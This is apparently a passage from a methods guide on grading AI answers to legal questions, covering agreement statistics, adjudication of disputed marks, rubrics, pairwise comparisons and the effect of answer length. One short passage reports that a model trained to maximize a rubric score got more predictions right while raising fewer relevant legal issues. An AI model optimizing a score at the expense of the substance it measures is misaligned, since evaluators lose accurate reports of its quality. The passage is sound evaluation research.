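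In *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026), a final-year law student and a research assistant with a law PhD graded statements of law that language models had drawn from EU court decisions. The paper reports an AC1 of 0.96 for their agreement. However, the experts judged 95 of the 100 statements valid, so a grader who approved all 100 without reading them would match that verdict 95 times. That grader would have an AC1 of about 0.95 and a kappa of exactly 0. Two of the three AI judges in the study did give every statement the top score.

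### More than two graders and finer scales

Cohen's kappa compares two graders. *Fleiss' kappa* handles three or more. It compares every pair of marks on each answer and estimates the agreement expected by chance from all graders' pooled marks. Each answer needs the same number of marks, but different people can grade different answers.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

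Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, even when some marks are missing. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can also treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as much worse than one between 4 and 5. Like Cohen's kappa, both statistics are sensitive to lopsided marks, and they also come to about 0.29 and 0.84 for the two systems above. In the EU study, when three students identified passages that give someone a legal power, their observed agreement was 89% but their alpha was only 0.25, because most passages confer no power.

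Percentages for groups of three can also mislead because two of the three will often agree by chance. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked three people with legal training to make 500 side-by-side comparisons of AI reasoning, with ties allowed. At least two of the three gave the same verdict in 96% of the comparisons, but the alpha was 0.615. If three people chose at random among three equally likely verdicts, at least two would agree 78% of the time. With only two possible verdicts, at least two would always agree.

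By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.80 is reliable and 0.67 is enough for tentative conclusions. These cutoffs are only conventions, and a tester should not apply them to AC1, which is much higher than alpha when most marks are the same. Researchers also describe similar values differently. Hu and colleagues call their 0.615 reasonably good, while Marino and colleagues call a slightly higher figure moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

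### How well legal graders agree in practice

Braun's *I beg to differ* (2023) reviewed how the makers of legal data sets for machine learning handle disagreement. According to van Dijck and colleagues' summary, it covered 29 publications and found averages of 0.76 for Cohen's kappa, 0.675 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.677 for Krippendorff's alpha. These averages cover different tasks, so the higher Cohen's kappa does not show that pairs of graders agree better than larger groups. The average alpha barely reaches the minimum for drawing tentative conclusions.

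People who use these data sets cannot see where the experts disagreed. Braun found that all traces of disagreement had been removed from every data set in the review, and that the publications often included little about how conflicting marks became a single "gold standard". A label that all the experts chose then looks the same as one that won by a single vote. Publishing each grader's marks would take almost no effort and would solve this problem.

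For AIReg-Bench, Marino and colleagues used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as tools for credit scoring or exam proctoring, and steered two thirds of them towards breaking the AI Act. After a training session, three experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely each excerpt was to comply with a particular article of the Act. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.651.

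Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts. One tended to score about 0.9 points too low and the other 0.6 points too high, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers reported this but kept both experts in the data. They were right to, because a tester who may drop graders after seeing their marks can produce almost any level of agreement. It is better to look for consistently harsh or lenient graders during training, when they can still adjust.

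The experts disagreed most about a credit scoring system and the Act's rules on risk management, where their three scores were 1, 5 and 5. Most of the study's analyses use the middle score, which is 5, so they don't reflect the one expert's objection. The researchers also asked the experts to flag excerpts they found difficult, but few did. Testers therefore cannot count on graders to point out doubtful cases.

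Agreement also depends heavily on what graders are looking for, even when the people and the documents stay the same. In the Italian study, one expert found 47 legal issues in the 20 shared judgments and the other found 37. On a standard measure of overlap between two lists, they scored 88% for issues and 97% for the citations relevant to each issue. Agreement varied more in the EU study. Groups of two or three students marked up 200 provisions separately. The researchers then told them where they had disagreed, but not what anyone else had written, and let them revise their marks. Finally, one of the researchers resolved the remaining conflicts.

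| What the students marked | Working alone | After revising | After the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to other laws | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Quantities | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Rights | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

(The first two rows give Cohen's kappa for two students, and the others Krippendorff's alpha for three.)

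Students could find a reference or a number with little interpretation, but deciding whether "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework" imposes an obligation or confers a power was much harder. A single average over all categories would hide this difference, so a tester should report agreement separately for each kind of judgment.

The first column shows how well a new grader with the same training would probably match the existing ones, and it is the figure to report as inter-rater reliability. The second shows how much disagreement remains after people have looked again. The last mostly shows the influence of one person, the arbiter. Van Dijck and colleagues had hoped that the arbiter would remove mistakes and leave genuine disagreements in place, but the agreement scores were so high that they suspect the arbiter imposed one reading of the guidelines. Reporting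 only the last column will make a paper's graders look far more reliable than they were.

### Whether graders agree with themselves

After finishing the 200 provisions, the three students marked 20 of them again, apparently without recognizing them. Each student's second marks were fairly consistent with their first on references and quantities, with kappas between 0.69 and 0.91. For rules of the form "if this, then that", the kappas were 0.39, 0.51 and −0.08. The third student matched their own earlier marks no better than chance, despite having agreed well with both colleagues in the main round, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.79.

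Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that the students often considered more than one answer justified. That is plausible, but a student who grew tired or changed approach would produce the same figures, and 20 provisions is a small sample. Some of the lowest kappas are again due to lopsided marks. On passages that rank one law above another, two students repeated 90% of their own decisions but each had a kappa of −0.05, because they marked hardly any such passages. On rights, by contrast, each student was fairly consistent, with kappas of 0.62, 1.00 and 1.00, but they agreed less well with each other, perhaps because each had a different idea of what a right is.

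Testers could easily copy this check, since it needs no additional graders. They can mix 30 or 40 answers that the graders have already marked into a later batch and compare the two sets of marks. If graders cannot reproduce their own marks, their disagreements with one another are weak evidence that they hold different views of the law.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

These statistics measure whether graders agree with each other, not whether they are right about the law. Suppose a system gives 70 right answers, 10 obviously wrong ones, and 20 with errors that only a specialist in the relevant state's law would notice. Two generalists mark the same 90 answers correct and the same 10 wrong. Percent agreement is 100%, kappa and AC1 are both 1, and the system appears to be 90% accurate when the true figure is 70%.

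Graders make the same mistake when they share a false belief, such as thinking a rule they all learned still applies after the legislature has repealed it. They also make the same mistake when they react to the same surface cue, such as a confident tone or the four numbered reasons with citations in the Alaska answer. Correcting for chance removes neither problem, because it accounts only for random agreement. The Polish examiners who at first shared the impression that AI-written judgments were legally valid would have scored high on any of these measures of agreement.

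Training can lead graders to make the same mistakes. If the person who leads the session misreads a statute, the graders all learn the misreading and agree more often. Recruiting graders from one firm or one professor's class carries a similar risk, so at least one grader should have a different background.

The most direct check is to plant answers that the tester has already verified against the law, including some that are confident and wrong. Obscure questions such as the one about West Virginia are especially useful here, because a grader who relies on general knowledge or on the look of the answer will probably fail them. If two graders agree on nearly everything but both approve eight of 20 planted errors, their agreement on the other answers deserves little trust. (A later section covers what a tester can infer about accuracy from agreement alone.)

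Graders should also write down the legal authority behind each mark. Two graders who both mark an answer correct may still disagree about the law if they relied on different provisions. If they have written those provisions down, the tester can look up both.

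## Telling a grader's mistake from a real legal dispute

When two lawyers mark the same AI answer differently, either one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking a provision, or both marks are defensible because the law or the tester's question is unclear.

Agreement statistics cannot show whether graders disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the law is really in dispute. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) illustrates this with a game in which eleven people, nearly all well-known lawyers or judges, looked at 25 figures shaped like the letter T and said which were taller than wide. Height and width differed by more than 5% in every figure, so a ruler would have settled each one, but the players had to judge by eye. They gave nine different sets of answers, and some pairs agreed on only three of the 25 figures. Two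 players agreed on all 25 because neither thought any T was taller than wide, and both were wrong about nine of them. Someone who saw only the answers could easily have taken the question for a matter of opinion.

### Rereading disputed documents

The best evidence on what causes disagreement in legal work comes from document review. When one side in an American lawsuit requests documents, the other side's lawyers search their client's files and decide which ones are *responsive*, meaning covered by the request. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, studied disagreements from a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference, a US government program that tests search methods. They expected most of the disputed documents to be borderline.

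In the exercise, law students and contract attorneys made 49,285 assessments for seven mock requests, about 7,000 for each. The teams whose search methods were being tested could appeal any assessment to the senior lawyer who had written the guidelines for that request. They appealed 2,976 assessments, or 6%, and won 89% of the appeals.

Grossman and Cormack sampled up to 50 overturned decisions for each request and each direction of change, a little over 600 in all. One of them reread each document and decided whether it was clearly responsive, clearly not responsive, or *arguable*, meaning that informed, reasonable people might disagree.

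| Senior lawyer changed the decision to | Senior lawyer clearly right | Arguable | Senior lawyer clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Not responsive | 89% | 3% | 8% |

Nearly 90% of the overturned decisions were therefore clear mistakes by the first reviewer, and about 5% were arguable. Some mistakes were glaring. One request was for documents about shredding or destroying evidence, and a contract attorney rejected an email whose writer expected to be shredding until 11 a.m. One arguable decision involved a joke about someone watching "manly Monday night Football", under a request for documents about football. The guidelines excluded jokes unless they mentioned a specific player, team or game, and lawyers could argue about whether a weekly broadcast counts as a specific game.

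The arguable share also varied by request. It was 20% among documents the senior lawyer had added to a request about a type of commodity deal, and zero among those added to a request about energy schedules. A tester therefore can't assume that 5% of disagreements in another field will be arguable.

Grossman had been the senior lawyer for the request about destroying evidence. Cormack reread 100 of her rulings and questioned ten, calling one clearly wrong and nine arguable. Grossman then reconsidered the ten in random order without seeing any earlier decision. She repeated five of her rulings, reversed three, and called two arguable. These were the most doubtful of the 100, and she had not had an "arguable" option the first time, so she was probably much more consistent on the rest. The two researchers agreed that a document was arguable in only one of the ten cases. Experts can disagree about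 whether a point is arguable, so a tester should not rely on one person to decide this.

The 5% is hard to generalize because of how the documents were selected. The exercise favored documents on which the teams' search methods had given conflicting results, which probably raised the arguable share. But the teams chose what to appeal and had reason to pick decisions they expected to overturn, and the study left out the roughly 300 appeals that failed. Both probably lowered the share. The researchers also acknowledge their close ties to the exercise, and they describe only Grossman's reconsideration as blind.

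Relevance to a request is also simpler to judge than most legal conclusions. The senior lawyer had written the guidelines and could say with authority what they meant, but no grader has that authority over a question such as how much power Congress has over foreign commerce.

### Seven teams without a key

In *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, Barnett and Godjevac describe a trial in which nobody managed to establish an answer key. To choose a document review provider, a company had five providers and two law firms code the same 28,209 documents, and it planned to use a law firm's decisions as the key. Each team had about three hours of training on the subject and then decided whether each email, together with its attachments, was responsive.

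All seven teams agreed on only 43% of the emails, and pairs of teams agreed on 75% on average. Individual teams marked between 23% and 54% of the emails as responsive. The company concluded that neither law firm's coding was accurate enough to serve as the answer key, and it could not pick a winner.

Barnett and Godjevac argue that relevance is a matter of degree and that each team set a different threshold for it. Their figures allow a partial test of this. The strictest and the most generous team disagreed about 34% of the emails, but fewer than 2% were emails that only the strictest team had called responsive. We would expect this if the two teams ranked the emails similarly but set different thresholds. A third team called 37% of the emails responsive, compared with the strictest team's 23%, yet it rejected 30% of those that the strictest team had accepted. A more generous threshold cannot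 explain those rejections. The third team and the strictest team must have understood the request differently or made many mistakes, and without an adjudicator we can't tell which.

### What disagreement among judges can reveal

Judges decide harder questions than document reviewers, and usually only one judge decides each case, so nobody sees how a colleague would have ruled. Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out what their decisions can still reveal. He defines three quantities:

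- *Inconsistency* is the probability that two judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently.
- *Indeterminacy* is the share of cases in which the law does not require a single result.
- *Error* is the share of cases in which a judge's decision conflicts with the result that the law requires.

Suppose judges receive cases at random, and one decides for the plaintiff in 29% of them and another in 62%. They must disagree in at least 33% of cases, the gap between the two rates, and could disagree in as many as 91% if they never both favored the plaintiff. Justices Thomas and Ginsburg cast liberal votes at these rates on the US Supreme Court between 2000 and 2009. Because they voted on the same cases, Fischman could measure how often they actually disagreed, which was in 41% of cases.

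Error and indeterminacy are harder to measure because nobody has a list of correct results. But the more cases have a single right answer, the more errors it takes to explain the same differences between judges. Fischman's example is a court of seven judges who favor one side in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. If every case has one right answer, the average error rate is lowest when the middle judge's 30% is correct. The other judges are then off by 20, 10, 5, 5, 20 and 30 percentage points, which averages 12.9 over all seven. If no judge ever errs, the law must leave the result open in at least 50% of cases, the gap between the highest and the lowest rate. The same method gives the values in between:

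| Share of cases with no single right answer | Lowest possible average error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 0% |

Fischman applied this to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. One judge granted 89% of claims and another granted 2%. If every claim had one right answer, judges decided at least 20% of them wrongly. If no judge erred, at least 84% of the claims had no single right answer. The data cannot show which point between these extremes is correct. Judges also had to decide whether they believed the applicant, so some of their disagreements were about facts.

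A tester whose two graders mark the same answers can use a simpler version. Whenever they disagree about an answer that has one right mark, exactly one of them is wrong. Write D for the share of answers they disagree about and U for the share with no single right mark. Then

lowest possible average error rate = (D − U) / 2

If two graders disagree about 20 of 100 answers and every answer has one right mark, they are wrong at least 10% of the time on average. Their error rate may be much higher than 10% because both can make the same mistake. If neither grader ever errs, at least 20 answers have no single right mark.

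Comparing approval rates can miss a lot of disagreement, since two judges may approve the same number of people but not the same people. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied Canadian refugee appeals, which go through two rounds, and used the second judge's decisions to check the first's. He estimated that judges who approve the same share of claimants would still disagree on 13% of them. His later work, which relies on fewer assumptions, found that decision-makers would disagree in at least 17% of all appeals. That is high given that they approve only 14% on average. Two decision-makers approving appeals at random at that rate would disagree about 24% of the time.

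Disagreement is much lower in some other fields. Judges' votes in labor and environmental cases at the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., are consistent with 90% of the cases being easy and 1% of the decisions being clear errors.

### When the question leaves something out

Experts may also disagree because nobody has told them exactly what to decide. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, had two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention that an applicant relied on, they predicted the outcome and marked the words that supported their prediction. This produced 76 pairs of markings, with an average kappa of only 0.24. The researchers then drew up a list of possible causes, which also suggests remedies for a tester:

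| Source of disagreement | Example | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine ambiguity | Legal sources support more than one interpretation | Treat the answer as arguable |
| Unclear text | The facts are long or repetitive | Rewrite the question |
| Missing context | The experts do not know exactly what the applicant claimed | Add the information |
| Noise | Careless marking or awkward software | Have graders look again |
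| Personal judgment | Experts differ in their training or opinions | Use graders with different backgrounds |
| Change over time | Courts change the law, or experts change their minds | Fix a date and re-test graders |

Missing context had the clearest effect. The average kappa was 0.09 on claims that the court's database had omitted, which were usually secondary, compared with 0.28 on the others. Kappa was also low, at 0.15, for the right to a fair trial. That right has many parts, and the experts said they needed to know which one the applicant had relied on.

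Xu and colleagues expected the experts to agree less on cases that had split the judges, but the experts agreed more (0.34 against 0.22). The researchers suggest that the law had since become settled. These are correlations from two experts, and agreement on individual words is a demanding standard. Still, a tester should check whether the question is complete before concluding that the law is unclear.

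### Tests with a known answer

Giving professionals a problem with a known answer can show how often they simply get the law wrong. For *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, made 19 undercover visits to commercial tax preparers. It had worked out the correct returns in advance and checked them with Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. Only two of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund.

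Ten of the visits involved a waitress with cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her. One preparer calculated her refund correctly. Four calculated a refund $654 too high because they left out the tips. Another three were $3,718 too high because they left out the tips and also claimed a tax credit for the child who lived elsewhere. A tester who used the most common answer as the key would have chosen a wrong one. The disagreement didn't reflect real uncertainty about the law, since tips are taxable.

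Some preparers also reached the right result for the wrong reason. All 19 correctly left out a credit for child-care expenses, but several did so because they thought the care provider's missing Social Security number ruled it out. The waitress could have claimed the credit despite the missing number if she had asked for it and failed to get it. The mechanic in the other scenario could not claim the credit because he and his wife had paid for care while they ran errands, and it covers only care that lets parents work or look for work. Preparers who relied on the missing number would get other clients' returns wrong.

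These results are weak evidence of how often lawyers err. GAO visited chains and avoided law firms and accountants, and GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) notes that in most states anyone may prepare returns for money, regardless of education. The answer key was also open to dispute. In an earlier test, described in GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2006), the Joint Committee on Taxation warned that a preparer might reasonably reach a different conclusion on certain issues. GAO added that the tax authority and the courts ultimately decide whether a return is accurate.

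### An adjudication procedure

A tester who has no such key has to look into the disagreements one by one. *Adjudication* is a second review, usually by a senior expert, that settles them. A procedure that allows for all the causes above could work as follows:

1. Two graders separately mark every answer correct or wrong. For each mark they write down the legal authority they relied on and a sentence of reasoning.
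2. Some days later, both graders receive the disputed answers again, mixed with others on which they agreed. They do not see any earlier marks, and they may now also choose "arguable".
3. If both graders now mark a disputed answer correct, or both mark it wrong, the tester looks up the authority they cite and accepts the mark if it holds up. The remaining disputed answers go to a senior reviewer, together with a random sample of those on which the graders agreed from the start.
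4. The senior reviewer researches each question and records a decision before reading the authorities that the graders cited. The reviewer does not know which answers are in dispute or who gave which mark. The possible decisions are correct, wrong, arguable and faulty question.
5. A second senior reviewer independently decides every answer that the first one called arguable, mixed with a few others. Several weeks later, the first reviewer decides a random sample of the same answers again.

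Hiding the earlier marks matters because people tend to go along with a decision they can see. Barnett and Godjevac cite a warning from medical coding research that reviewers are more likely to approve a choice than to make it independently. Without an "arguable" option, a reviewer has to mark an answer "correct" or "wrong" even when the law is in dispute, which hides the dispute. The arbiter in the study of EU legislation may have done this.

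Reviewers can also use "arguable" to avoid research, so the label should require evidence. The reviewer should write out the best argument for each side and cite authority in force in the relevant jurisdiction on the relevant date. If no authority has decided the question, the reviewer should explain how existing law could support each conclusion. Finding the question difficult is not enough. When researchers asked judges and laypeople to rate the difficulty of cases, those who took a minority position gave higher ratings the smaller their minority was, so a grader who finds a question unusually hard may just be wrong about it. If the reviewer cannot find the answer, the question should go to a specialist in that state's law.

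### Working through 100 answers

Suppose the two graders agree that 62 of 100 answers are correct and 18 are wrong, and disagree about the other 20. When they reconsider those 20, they agree that five are correct and four are wrong. In most of these nine cases, one grader had misread the answer or overlooked a citation. The remaining 11 go to the senior reviewer, along with 20 of the 80 answers the graders agreed on at first.

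Of the 11, the reviewer finds two correct and three wrong. One of these five depends on a provision like West Virginia's, which one grader had missed. Two more come from faulty questions that did not specify whether an expired rule counts. The reviewer calls the last four arguable, but the second senior reviewer agrees about only three, having found a recent decision that binds courts in the relevant state and makes the fourth answer wrong.

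Among the 20 agreed answers, the first reviewer finds one that both graders had marked correct although it was wrong.

| | First marks | After blind reconsideration | After senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62 | 67 | 68 |
| Wrong | 18 | 22 | 27 |
| Arguable | – | – | 3 |
| Faulty question | – | – | 2 |
| Still in dispute | 20 | 11 | 0 |

Of the 20 disagreements, 15 were mistakes, three reflected real legal disputes, and two came from badly written questions. At the start, the system's accuracy could have been from 62% to 82%, depending on which grader was right. After the tester removed the two faulty questions, accuracy was 69% if none of the three arguable answers counted as correct and 72% if all of them did. The first senior reviewer had to research only 31 of the 100 answers.

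The largest remaining uncertainty is about the answers the graders agreed on. One error in a sample of 20 suggests about four among all 80, but the true number could plausibly be from one to 17. Checking more of these answers would now improve the result more than further debate over the three arguable ones.

The tester should also publish the first senior reviewer's re-test results. If the reviewer changes one decision in ten, reporting that is enough. If the reviewer changes three or four in ten, the second senior reviewer should decide all 31 answers independently.

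## Scoring long answers by rubric or by side-by-side comparison

A single mark of correct, wrong or arguable suits an answer that makes one claim. A memo to a client makes dozens, and it may get nine points right but overlook the deadline that decides the case. Testers score such answers either with a rubric, which splits the answer into points that a grader can check, or with side-by-side comparisons, in which the grader judges whole answers against each other.

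### How a rubric works

Criteria in a rubric can have positive points, for something a good answer contains, or negative points, for a fault. A grader decides which criteria apply to an answer, adds up their points, and divides by the sum of all the positive ones. Here is a short rubric for the question of whether Alaska may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits (it may not), applied to four answers:

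| Criterion | Points | "No", with a reason | "No" and nothing else | "No", with a false citation | "Yes", with false citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that Alaska may not make the deduction | +9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Explains that the child support statute does not grant the power | +5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lists the statutes and regulations searched | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites a provision for something it does not contain | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
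| Discusses an unrelated program | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total out of 16 | | 12 (75%) | 9 (56%) | 1 (6%) | −10 (−63%) |

The scores depend heavily on the weights. A "no" with a false citation scores far lower than a bare "no", which makes sense if a lawyer might copy the citation into a court filing. The answer with the false citation would have scored 38% if the penalty were −3 instead of −8. The bare "no" gets more than half the points without any reasoning, so a tester who cares about reasoning should give reasoning more weight.

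The tester also has to decide how to combine scores from different questions. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical tasks such as legal consultations and drafting, divides the total points earned by the total points available, so questions with more points count for more. Averaging the percentage scores for each question instead gives every question the same weight. A system that earns 10 of 10 points on one question and 10 of 40 on another scores 40% by the first method and 62.5% by the second.

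### Rubrics from experts

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for 500 legal tasks, with 10 to 30 criteria per task and 9,092 in all. Lawyers based the questions on their own practice and then wrote the criteria. They assigned each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" (8 to 10 points) to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10), and then chose an exact weight. Each criterion had to be either true or false of an answer, cover only one thing, and contain everything a grader needs to apply it. Criteria also could not overlap, so that an answer would not lose points twice for one mistake. One negative criterion deducts points for discussing section 355 of the federal tax code where it is irrelevant.

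Independent experts who reviewed the rubrics, including a similar set for finance, agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. However, when two experts applied the criteria to AI answers on 101 tasks, their average kappa was only 0.589. The 93.9% may overstate agreement because, unlike kappa, it isn't corrected for chance, and because reviewers tend to approve a choice someone else has already made. Still, it seems easier for experts to agree that an answer should explain a risk to the client than to agree that a particular answer has explained it.

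### Rubrics from court judgments

Paying lawyers to write thousands of criteria is expensive. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, instead had a language model extract rubrics from 24,406 Korean district court judgments. They call the result LEGIT, short for "legal issue trees". Each tree has the plaintiff's claim and the court's order at the top. The issues the court had to resolve to reach that order are listed below, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion.

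In one case, a dead person's beneficiaries sued an insurance company for payment. The company's liability depended on whether the death was an accident under the policy, which required a sudden, fortuitous and external event. A death from choking would count as external, but one from an existing illness would not. The AI system receives the facts and the claim, and has to predict the court's order and explain its reasoning.

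An answer can earn up to 10 points: 5 for predicting the court's order correctly, up to 2 for raising the issues the court addressed, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. Suppose a case has four issues below the claim. A system that raises three of them, gets two right and predicts the wrong order earns 2 × 3/4 + 3 × 2/4 = 3 points. A system that predicts the right order without discussing any issue earns 5 points, and so does one that gets all four issues right but the order wrong.

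Two groups of Korean lawyers separately applied the rubrics to answers on 44 cases, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.87. This is much higher than the 0.589 in PRBench, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 0.87 is for total scores, in which differences on individual issues can cancel out, while the 0.589 is for individual criteria. The Korean lawyers also had an easier task, since they only had to check whether an answer matched the court's conclusion, not decide whether the court was right.

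A rubric of this kind measures how closely an answer follows one court's judgment. The judgment may not mention a good argument that neither party raised, and a system that finds it then gets no credit. Lee and colleagues also left out cases likely to involve a judge's discretion, such as those about damages or shares of fault, so their rubrics are untested on some of the questions that are hardest to grade.

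The point scheme can also affect how systems behave if developers train on it. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model to maximize its LEGIT score, it predicted more orders correctly and reached more correct conclusions, but it raised fewer of the relevant issues.

### How comparisons become a ranking

In a side-by-side comparison, the tester removes the authors' names and puts the two answers in random order. The simplest way to summarize many comparisons is each system's *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it won. But the win rate depends on the opponents, so a system that mostly faced weak ones will look better than it is.

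The *Bradley–Terry model* corrects for this. It gives each system a strength, s, and assumes that the chance of system A beating system B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Software then finds the strengths that make the graders' actual choices most probable. To convert a win rate w between two systems into a difference in strength, turn the formula around:

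s_A − s_B = ln(w / (1 − w))

If system A beats system B 75% of the time, the difference in their strengths is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. If B also beats a third system, C, 75% of the time, then A is about 2.20 stronger than C and should beat it 90% of the time. If testing shows that A beats C only 60% of the time, a single scale of strength doesn't describe the graders' preferences well, perhaps because they value different things in different pairs.

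Strengths are only relative, because adding 5 to each would leave every prediction unchanged. A high strength therefore doesn't show that a system's answers are correct or even acceptable.

### Fifty-one lawyers try both methods

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods directly. The researchers took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks resemble work at large American law firms, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding weaknesses in a motion. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take positions, and nuance. They produced 50 answers for each task at each level.

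The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
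| How often the answer from the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per comparison or rubric score | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

To calculate the *rank correlation*, the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgments on a task, ranked the three levels, and compared that ranking with the intended order. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the reverse order. "Excellent" ranked above "intermediate" in 29 of the 30 tasks with side-by-side comparison, but in only 17 with rubrics.

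The 0.908 came from combining the lawyers' choices. Individually, they chose the answer from the higher level only two times in three. There were about 17 comparisons for each task and pair of levels. If 17 lawyers each have a 67% chance of choosing the intended answer and decide independently, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time. A tester who can afford only one or two lawyers per question should expect results closer to 67%.

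Combining more scores does not help in the same way if the rubric measures the wrong thing. On individual positive criteria, an "excellent" and an "intermediate" answer received the same points in 75% of comparisons. The "excellent" one received more in 14% and fewer in 11%. Removing penalties barely changed the lawyers' results, so penalties were not the cause.

Other rubrics might have done better than Harvey's. Harvey's had between 2 and 26 criteria per task, while every rubric in PRBench has at least 10. Harvey's criteria also mostly checked completeness, which was only one of the six qualities the researchers varied.

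None of the six qualities is legal correctness. An "intermediate" answer may therefore have been shallower than an "excellent" one but just as correct, in which case a rubric that checks for correct legal points should give them similar scores. The experiment shows that comparisons were better at detecting the differences the researchers had created, but it doesn't show that they are better at detecting legal errors.

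Another reason for caution is that the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience preferred the answer from the higher level in only 56% of comparisons, compared with 75% for the three with three years or less. These groups are small, but senior lawyers may value something the researchers didn't vary.

Comparisons save less time than the table suggests when there are many answers. Ranking three answers takes about 6 minutes with comparisons and 14 with a rubric. But six answers form 15 pairs, and comparing them all takes about as long as scoring all six with a rubric. For ten answers, comparing every pair would take 86 minutes, while rubric scoring would take 47. Testers with many systems therefore usually compare only some of the pairs and use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the rest.

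All eight AI graders that the researchers tried also did better with comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, favored the answer from the higher level 89% of the time in comparisons and 47% with rubrics. (A later section covers how to validate AI judges.)

### How much of it was length

The "excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. Length was therefore a *confounding factor*, and the main results can't show whether the lawyers were responding to length or quality.

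To find out, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the "excellent" answer in each pair and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, about as much longer than the "excellent" answer as the old version had been shorter. If the "excellent" answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the new version would have about 2,800. The win rate for the "excellent" answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. It would have stayed about the same if the lawyers hadn't cared about length.

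The researchers split the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q. They assumed that being longer helps the "excellent" answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage above chance. If both answers were equally long, the "excellent" one would win about 57% of the time. The share of the advantage not associated with length is about 34%, but with only 12 lawyers, it could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

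This does not prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer memo may be better if it covers more exceptions, and the new weaker answers may have gained useful content along with the extra words. But the 57% is close to the 54.2% for rubrics in the main experiment, so much of the apparent advantage of comparisons may have come from length. Nobody has repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so the size of any remaining advantage is unknown.

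Length also affects rubric scores, but in both directions, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion and more chances to lose points. When GPT-5.4 applied Harvey's rubrics, average positive points rose from 9.4 for "intermediate" answers to 10.3 for "excellent" ones, but deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the "excellent" answers scored slightly lower overall, 7.3 against 7.5. Writing more doesn't guarantee a high rubric score. In Akyürek and colleagues' tests, the three wordiest models wrote nearly twice as much as the best ones.

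### Sixteen professors judge their peers

The contract law study by Salinas and colleagues compared answers that had no intended ranking. The sixteen professors came from fourteen American law schools and taught from the same casebook. They submitted questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Ten were about particular cases or code sections, ten about legal doctrines, ten about invented facts, and ten about the policy behind a rule.

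Each professor then answered ten questions that someone else had written. They were told to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid research. The AI answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook. The professors made 2,918 comparisons and never judged their own answers.

The AI answers won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors' answers, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry difference of about 1.12. Every professor preferred the AI answers more often than not, though one did so only 56% of the time. Individual professors' answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with AI. By win rate, NotebookLM was level with one professor and ahead of all the others. The Bradley–Terry ranking also included NotebookLM's frequent losses to Gemini, and it placed the best professor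 below Gemini and above NotebookLM.

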